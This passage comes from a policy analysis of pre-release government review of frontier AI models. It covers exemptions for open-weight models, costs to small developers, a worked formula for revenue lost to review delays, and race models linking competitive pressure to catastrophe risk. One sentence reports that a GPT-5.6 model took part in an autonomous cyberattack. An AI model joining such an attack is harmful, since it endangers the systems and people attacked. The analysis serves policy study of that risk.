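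Officials probably had competition in mind. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and are not subject to American review, so a 30-day hold on Nvidia's open models would delay Nvidia but not its Chinese rivals. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early restrictions on open models. They argue that these models increase competition and help defenders, and that without them a few companies with closed models would control the market.

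A second defence of the exemption is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. By the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of hacking ability, defenders have had months to look for flaws with an equally capable closed model. If they used that time well, a 30-day review of the open-weight model would add little security. That condition is doubtful for school districts and water plants, which patch slowly. The argument also fails once an open-weight model matches the best closed models. In July, Kimi K3 trailed them by about four months, or about five weeks by Artificial Analysis's ranking.

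An engineer at Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the parameters of the largest models changes little, because few people have enough computing power to run them on a threatening scale. ChinaTalk countered this kind of reasoning with a scenario in which criminal groups and terrorists get enough computing power to turn such a model against China itself. Because computing power can be rented, the scenario is plausible for a well-funded group, though much less so for a lone amateur.

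Developers of open-weight models could undergo a review without losing much if they sold access to a model before releasing its parameters. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the parameters on 27 July. A 30-day review that started on 16 July would have delayed the parameters by 19 days and the paid service not at all. If testers had found a serious problem during the review, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the service. It would have lost some of the attention that a free download brings but kept the revenue. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese developers can accept releasing the parameters later.

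The exemption also gives American developers a reason to publish their models' parameters. A company with a model just above the cyber threshold could avoid the 30-day wait by doing so, though this is the least reversible way to release a model. Most leading developers would not give away a flagship model to save 30 days, because they earn their money by selling access. But the wait might influence a company that was undecided between publishing the parameters and selling access.

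### Large developers and small ones

Thomas found that FDA regulation cut the research productivity of small American drug companies far more than that of large ones. AI reviews could also hurt small developers more, because a large part of the cost is the same for every developer. If preparing special versions of a model, answering testers and keeping records cost $2 million per launch, that would be 4% of a year's revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, but 0.005% for OpenAI, whose revenue is running at $40 billion a year. In its settlement over Fable 5, Anthropic also promised to provide the government with staff and a share of its computing capacity, and few start-ups could offer either.

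The American framework avoids most of this by covering only the strongest closed models, which small companies do not make. For now, the exempt companies carry less of the burden than the incumbents. A newcomer would meet the problem when its first model reached the threshold, because it would have no older model to sell during the review and little experience of dealing with the NSA.

Secrecy is the more immediate disadvantage. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes a September letter in which more than 25 organisations of the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the briefings, and the coalition argued that this entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing the rules. A company that knows the terms can schedule its tests, keep the right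 records and plan its launch around the window, while one that does not can only ask the government during development. So far this puts companies that might become covered at a disadvantage, but there is no known case of one losing customers because of it.

The worst case is a government that chooses between competitors. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting through that of a rival, perhaps one his family had invested in. It gives no evidence that this has happened. But officials did choose the roughly 20 companies that first received GPT-5.6, and the administration has fought Anthropic in court over its Pentagon contract. A published standard would make favouritism easier to detect, because a rejected company could show that it had met the standard.

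It is unclear from the companies' public positions who expects to gain. According to 高, Anthropic wants compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models, OpenAI wants one federal law in place of differing state laws, and Google proposes an industry-backed body under federal supervision to verify safety audits. Any of these would be easier for established companies to bear than for a newcomer. But that would also be true if each company sincerely thought its proposal was the safest, and Anthropic's proposal would give the government more power over Anthropic than over the developers that trail it.

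### Whether passing a review helps sell a model

A review could also help the companies that go through it. Banks and government agencies are cautious buyers, and evidence that a model has passed an official test might win their business. Those sales might make up for the delay in release.

Sales to the US government suggest how this could work. Federal agencies generally buy cloud software only after it has security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported on 4 August, 26 days after GPT-5.6's general release, that agencies could use the model through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had the authorisation. OpenAI could add the new model to an authorised product, which gave it an advantage over companies without one. This advantage did not depend on the model's safety record, because the authorisation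 covers the security of the service and not what the model can do. The sales went ahead only weeks after a GPT-5.6 model had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack.

The new American review offers no such certificate. The government has published neither the test nor the results, so a bank that hears a model has passed cannot know what it passed. Hogue-Spears advises compliance departments to decide, before deploying a model, what evidence they need, and to have a tested replacement ready in case the supplier has to withdraw it. A public summary of each review would give them some of that evidence with little burden on the developer.

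Chinese developers get a clearer reward from filing. The CAC publishes the list of filed services, each product displays its number, and any company that builds an app on a filed model can use the lighter registration. By 30 June 2026, 598 apps and functions had completed it. A Chinese business would save months by choosing a filed model over an unfiled one, so Baidu or Alibaba, once filed, can offer customers something a late competitor can't. Hogue-Spears argues more generally that published requirements shorten the path to market for companies that prepare, because they know what evidence to collect. Ernie Bot's 16 days fit this, although Baidu had been preparing for months and officials had good reason to want a quick success.

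### Whether the cut from 90 days to 30 was regulatory chill

The cut looks like regulatory chill, because Trump cited the lead over China as his reason for refusing the 90-day draft when no developer had yet lost anything to a review.

Another possible explanation is that officials decided 30 days was enough for testing. Published testing times support that view, since no outside tester in 2025 or early 2026 took longer than three weeks. But the window was also meant to give the government and its partners time to fix their own systems, and Washington had needed about two months to respond to Mythos. No official explained why that work would now take half as long. Some companies had also pushed for the shortest window they could get, and they may have done so because they disliked waiting, not because they feared China.

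The fear may also have been reasonable. In the earlier example, a 90-day window adds 69 days, about half the lead that American models had over Kimi K3 in July. Avoiding a loss of that size is a real reason to shorten a rule, but the loss was a forecast, and the White House published no estimate of the security it gave up.

The government's next actions fit chill less well. Ten days after the signing, it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and two weeks after that it held back GPT-5.6. An administration afraid to slow its own companies would probably not have done either. Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead in July, and two weeks later officials still finished the framework with a 30-day window. They weakened the written rule but kept the power to delay launches informally, which may be worse for companies than a 90-day window they could plan around.

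The exemption for open-weight models is a stronger example. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, and Chinese competition is strongest in this part of the market. Officials exempted them before any American developer had lost customers there because of the review. Advisers told the companies that the government would not test these models for now, so the decision could change.

China's government narrowed its 2023 chatbot rules between the draft and the final version. The draft would have required all the data used to train a chatbot to comply with official information controls. Chinese developers, like others, had relied on text from the wider internet, and the rule would have set them back by months. The final version applied the controls only to the output of publicly available services. Teng (2023) reported that experts thought Beijing had diluted the draft to encourage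 domestic companies in an industry that Americans dominated. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the New York Times that influential companies had also lobbied during the drafting.

Chinese regulators sometimes tighten control over AI despite fears of falling behind. In 2025 they slowed approvals of self-driving systems after a crash killed three students in a Xiaomi car that was using its driving assistant, even though carmakers had already prepared for mass production. In December 2025, when Chinese models were much closer to American ones than in 2023, draft rules for companion chatbots revived the requirement that companies train only on approved data.

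## When a 30-day or a 90-day delay matters: a worked calculation

Exempting some developers from a review changes who launches first. The others' losses also depend on how long the review lasts, how large their head start was, and how many customers never come back. Assigning a number to each factor gives an estimate that anyone can redo with different assumptions.

### The formula

A review can cost a developer sales in two ways. The new model starts earning later, and some customers may go to a rival in the meantime and stay there.

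loss = r × d + r × θ × T

Here r is the daily revenue that the new model adds, d is the effective delay in days, θ is the share of the model's customers who do not return, and T is the number of days they would have stayed. The term r × d covers sales that come late, and r × θ × T covers the lasting loss from competitive displacement.

Customers have a strong reason to leave only while a rival sells an equally good model and the developer cannot yet sell its own. The head-start rule gives the number of these exposed days:

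exposed days = max(0, extra delay − g)

If the developer's head start, g, is 47 days and the extra delay is 69 days, customers have 69 − 47 = 22 exposed days in which to leave.

The break-even delay is the longest effective delay that creates no exposed days, and it equals g if the rival does not wait. Up to that point, the developer loses only late sales. This is true for any values of θ and T, so the break-even delay is more reliable than any dollar estimate.

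### Choosing the inputs

With 21 days of other pre-launch work, a 30-day review window delays launch by d = 9 days, and a 90-day window by d = 69 days.

For r, the high estimate from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is $28 million a day. Anthropic's figures give similar or lower values. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $81 billion a year, or $222 million a day. A new model that brought in 11% of that, Fable 5's share among Ramp's businesses, would earn $24 million a day. Ramp's July breakdown, which Willison reproduces, puts Fable 5 at 8.0% of Anthropic spending, which would make r about $18 million. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that the annual rate rose by $10 billion in October, adding $27 million a day in revenue, but the increase includes growth unrelated to any new model.

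Delayed sales hurt a developer more when its bills are still due on schedule. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $108 billion a year. Nearly all its commitments are for computing capacity, and a safety review does not postpone them.

A full year is a generous value for T. On OpenRouter, fewer than 13% of the accounts that started with any of five companies' models were still active in the twelfth week. Businesses that buy directly probably stay longer.

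The suspension of Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 helps bound θ. By the last week of June, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter was 5% lower than in the launch week, and its share of all traffic had fallen by 15% (3.1 percentage points). If the suspension had caused the entire loss of share and none of the customers had returned, θ would be 15%.

The true figure was probably much lower, since Z.ai's new model also drew traffic in those weeks and the July figures from Ramp and Vercel show no lasting loss. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article citing people who know the companies' finances, reports that the limits on Fable 5 were the main reason Anthropic's growth slowed in June, and that it has since recovered.

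Anthropic's third-quarter results leave some doubt. Revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which examines the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) put the growth at 45% in three months and called that slow by Anthropic's standards. Customers who left in June could be part of the reason, but Mowshowitz blames unpopular models, a strong new model from OpenAI and Fable 5's rules on keeping customers' data, none of which is a delay.

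All 19 days of the suspension were exposed days, because customers could buy GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about as good. Losing 5% of customers over 19 days is about 0.25% a day, and losing 15% is about 0.8% a day. With r at $28 million and T at 365 days, each exposed day costs about $26 million at the lower rate and $82 million at the higher one, on top of the late sales.

These rates are for all of Anthropic's traffic, not just Fable 5's. If customers who leave also stop buying the company's older models, the lasting loss should be calculated from the company's total daily revenue. For OpenAI that is about $110 million, which would make the lasting loss about four times as large. The break-even delays would stay the same.

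### The five cases

The table applies the formula to a developer with OpenAI's revenue of about $40 billion a year. In cells with a range, the lower figure uses the 0.25% leaving rate and the higher one uses 0.8%. The break-even window is the break-even delay plus the 21 days of other work.

| Case | Head start | Loss, 30-day window | Loss, 90-day window | Break-even delay (window) | Deciding input |
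|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All close rivals wait equally | Any | $0.25 billion | $1.9 billion | None | Whether the waits are really equal |
| A close domestic rival does not wait | 47 days | $0.25 billion | $2.5–3.7 billion | 47 days (68) | The head start |
| A foreign follower does not wait | 133 days | $0.25 billion | $1.9 billion | 133 days (154) | Which estimate of the lag is right |
| An open-weight follower learns from released models | 133 days | $0.25 billion | $1.9 billion | 266 days (287) | How much of the delay passes on to the follower |
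| AI doubles the pace of research, and a foreign follower does not wait | 67 days | $0.25 billion | $2.0–2.1 billion | 67 days (88) | The speed-up |

In every row, the 30-day window costs a company only late sales. The 90-day window costs about 5% of a year's revenue even when every rival waits too, so applying the same delay to everyone protects a company's position against rivals but doesn't prevent the lost income. If partner access has to follow the review, as under Executive Order 14409, every break-even window is 14 days shorter.

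The result for a close domestic rival depends heavily on the head start. Gemini 3 Pro had a head start of only 23 days, which would put the break-even window at 44 days. A developer that launches on the same day as its rival or later has no head start, so every day of extra delay is an exposed day. A 30-day window would then cost $0.5 billion to $1.0 billion, and a 90-day window $3.7 billion to $7.6 billion, or 9% to 19% of a year's revenue. Having no head start is common, since most launches by leading developers do not set a record.

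OpenAI was roughly in that position when it held back GPT-5.6, which scored slightly below Fable 5. Fable 5 was on sale again for the last eight days of the hold, yet OpenAI's revenue grew quickly after the launch. That is a reason to prefer the lower leaving rate, at least for short delays.

Neither window leaves exposed days against the foreign follower, although the 90-day one uses up about half the lead. If the lead was only 37 days, as Artificial Analysis's ranking of Kimi K3 implied, the 90-day window would leave 32 exposed days and cost $2.8 billion to $4.5 billion. The 30-day window would still only delay sales.

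Some customers will accept a cheaper model that is good enough, so they may leave before a rival catches up. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz calculates that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter go to models that are not state of the art. The six models that handle most of the traffic deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. Delaying the newest model for review hardly affects customers who were never going to buy it, and a month's delay matters little compared with a price difference that large.

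For the open-weight follower, the table assumes that half the leader's delay passes to the follower, so the lead shrinks by 3% under the 30-day window and 26% under the 90-day one. If none of the delay passes on, the result is the same as for any foreign follower. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI restraint between two countries, and in its model, similarly, a follower that relies little on the spread of the leader's knowledge erases a lead faster.

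Doubling the pace of research halves the 133-day head start to about 67 days, slightly less than the delay from a 90-day window, so the follower would launch first. Research would have to move almost 15 times as fast for the 9-day delay from a 30-day window to have the same effect. These figures somewhat overstate the risk because they leave out what the developer gains by using its new model internally during the wait.

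By the formula, lost customers matter more than late sales when θ, the share of customers who never return, is larger than d divided by T. That threshold is 2.5% for a 9-day delay and 19% for a 69-day delay, and 19% is above the highest estimate from the summer of 2026.

### A known deadline and an open-ended wait

Two reviews with the same average delay can have different costs. Suppose a developer with a 47-day head start faces a review that always delays the launch by 30 days. It loses $840 million in late sales but still launches 17 days before its rival. If the delay is instead equally likely to be 0 or 60 days, the average loss in late sales is the same, but half the time the rival is alone on the market for 13 days. This adds between $170 million and $530 million to the average loss. The chance of no delay does not offset this, because launching 47 days ahead instead of 17 does not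 win back the customers lost when the delay is 60 days.

People can also overestimate how long an open-ended delay will last. On 18 June, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that Fable 5 would return around 22 July, three weeks later than it actually did, and gave a 10% chance that it would stay off sale beyond January 2027.

FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares its forecasts from before and during the suspension.

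| Forecast | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 (median) | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance that it sells shares to the public before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |
| Its market value 90 days after the sale, in a bad case (10th percentile) | $750 billion | $627 billion |

Expected revenue did not change, but the bad outcomes became worse. After the government lifted the order, the bad-case value recovered to about $720 billion, and Anthropic sold its shares in November, earlier than the median forecast. One company's forecasts are weak evidence of what investors thought. Still, the bad-case value fell by over $100 billion, while Anthropic missed a few hundred million dollars in sales. Uncertainty about what the government might do next can therefore matter more to a company than the weeks of lost sales.

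Some of that uncertainty has lasted. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list many hypothetical risks in a prospectus, but the government had already taken this kind of action against Anthropic.

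The leaving rates in the formula come from a suspension with no end date, so they probably overstate how many customers would leave during a review with a known deadline.

### One long delay or a delay on every release

Suppose a developer launches a model every 75 days, and each one adds $28 million to daily revenue. That growth is fast but plausible, since Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose by $34 billion between May and the end of October. Starting from revenue of $40 billion a year, the developer would earn about $70 billion over the next 12 months from its old and new models.

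| Delay | On one launch | On all five launches in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days (30-day window) | $0.25 billion | $1.3 billion (2% of the year's revenue) |
| 69 days (90-day window) | $1.9 billion | $9.7 billion (14%) |

These figures count only late sales. The developer still launches a model every 75 days, because it builds the next model while the government reviews the current one. The first 69-day delay cuts its public lead over a foreign follower from 133 days to 64, and the lead then stays at 64.

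Opponents of review often say that delays compound, which is true if each review also slows research, for example by taking up engineers' time or cutting the revenue that pays for chips. If each review set research back by three days, five reviews would shorten the company's lead by 15 days, and it could not recover those days by skipping the next review.

Delays also accumulate when a review takes longer than the time between launches. If the same testers need 90 days for each model and a new one arrives every 75 days, each model waits 15 days longer than the last. The five launches would then be late by 69, 84, 99, 114 and 129 days, and the late sales would cost $13.9 billion. With a new model every 60 days, the wait would grow by 30 days per model. In either case, a 30-day review would finish before the next model arrived.

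Repeated delays matter more when rivals do not wait. The six record-setting models whose head starts had ended by the summer of 2026 led by between 23 and 126 days. An extra delay of 69 days would have put a rival first in three of the six cases, while an extra nine days would not have done so in any. A developer that loses one race can win the next, but one that waits 69 extra days every time would lose about half. Customers who forgave one late model might also start choosing whichever company is usually first, so the leaving rate could rise. This cannot be tested with the 2026 evidence, because each company had only one such hold.

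### Race models and the pressure to rush

The loss formula treats safety as fixed, but economists and AI researchers have modeled races in which companies or countries choose how careful to be. In these models, caution slows a developer down, so a review that changes the size of a lead can also change how safe the winner is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

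When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The second team can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. At this value of s, the extra risk of disaster just cancels what the second team would gain by winning, so it does not try. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3. In this model, a review that delays only the leader and uses up half its lead would therefore halve the leader's safety level. The 69-day delay uses up about half the lead over the foreign follower.

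The model doesn't include review, but it is easy to add a minimum safety level, m, for every team. The leader can then choose m + Δ, because no rival can go below m to overtake it. With a minimum of 0.5, a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Executive Order 14409 sets no such minimum, since a developer can launch after the window whatever the testers find. An equal wait on its own lowers every team's score by the same amount and doesn't change the pressure to cut safety, except that teams can do any safety work that fits inside the wait without losing their place.

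Information about rivals can also raise the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everybody knows them all. This is an argument for keeping each company's test results confidential. It does not apply to the pass mark, because a company cannot learn from it how close its rivals are.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose to race or to pause. If both pause, the odds that the frontrunner wins are e^(Δ/σ) to 1, where Δ is the frontrunner's lead and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. A racing country sets its safety at 0.85 instead of 1, which gives it 0.15 of extra speed. If only the frontrunner pauses, its odds become e^((Δ − 0.15)/σ) to 1, so it remains the favourite only if its lead exceeds 0.15. This is the same comparison between a head start and an extra delay,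 with chance added. The larger σ is, the less the lead or the pause affects the odds.

These two models treat the loss from waiting alone as a loss of position. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much that position is worth. In its model, three labs race through a takeoff period in which AI speeds up AI research, and each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have built. Otherwise they compete for a commercial prize, and each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning it by about 1.08. A lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

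A lab's odds of winning depend only on differences in arrival dates, so a delay that applies to every lab doesn't change them. Leaving aside any safety benefit, each lab then loses only 0.25% of its expected payoff per month of delay, because it gets its money later. A lab that waits alone loses about 2.75% a month, 11 times as much, because it also becomes less likely to win. For the 69-day delay, the loss is about 0.6% if all the labs wait and 6% if only one does.

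Those figures depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. When Gan assumed a 25% chance instead, the rewards for speed that fit the model were much weaker. A lab that waited alone would then lose about 0.6% a month, only a little over twice the loss from a shared delay. The model also leaves out the labs' revenue from customers during the race, which the loss formula measures.

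An equal delay for every lab removes the penalty for waiting, but each lab can still gain by doing its research faster than the others, because a review before release does not limit research. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which requires safety audits but does not limit speed. A rule that set the same research share for every lab would stretch the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If one lab alone slowed down that much, its rivals would slow only slightly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

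Audits could still make the race safer, but the labs' response would offset part of the benefit. When Gan made every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raised their research share from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. A review that makes developers confident in their safeguards might also lead them to move faster.

Anthropic's prospectus fits the prediction that companies will not slow down alone. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to help improve AI.

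*To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that an unsafe developer risks a setback that hurts only itself, and that this risk grows each time it cuts a corner. Safe developers spend more and move more slowly. Caution protects a developer's own project, so it has a reason to be careful even without a rule. This assumption fits the risk of a recall like Fable 5's better than the risk of a cyberattack on somebody else's hospital.

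*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's previous move. A laboratory game is very different from a company's decision-making, but the result suggests another problem with unequal review. The developer that waits longest may fall behind and then cut corners on its next model to catch up.

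A review that delays every company equally can also make a separate agreement to slow down harder to keep. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), companies that have agreed to pace their research can see each other's progress only after a lag, once a model is in use. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, because a company that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. A review that delays every launch by nine or 69 days lengthens that lag by the same amount. Government testers see the models before launch and could warn the other companies, but they would need permission to share what they learn.
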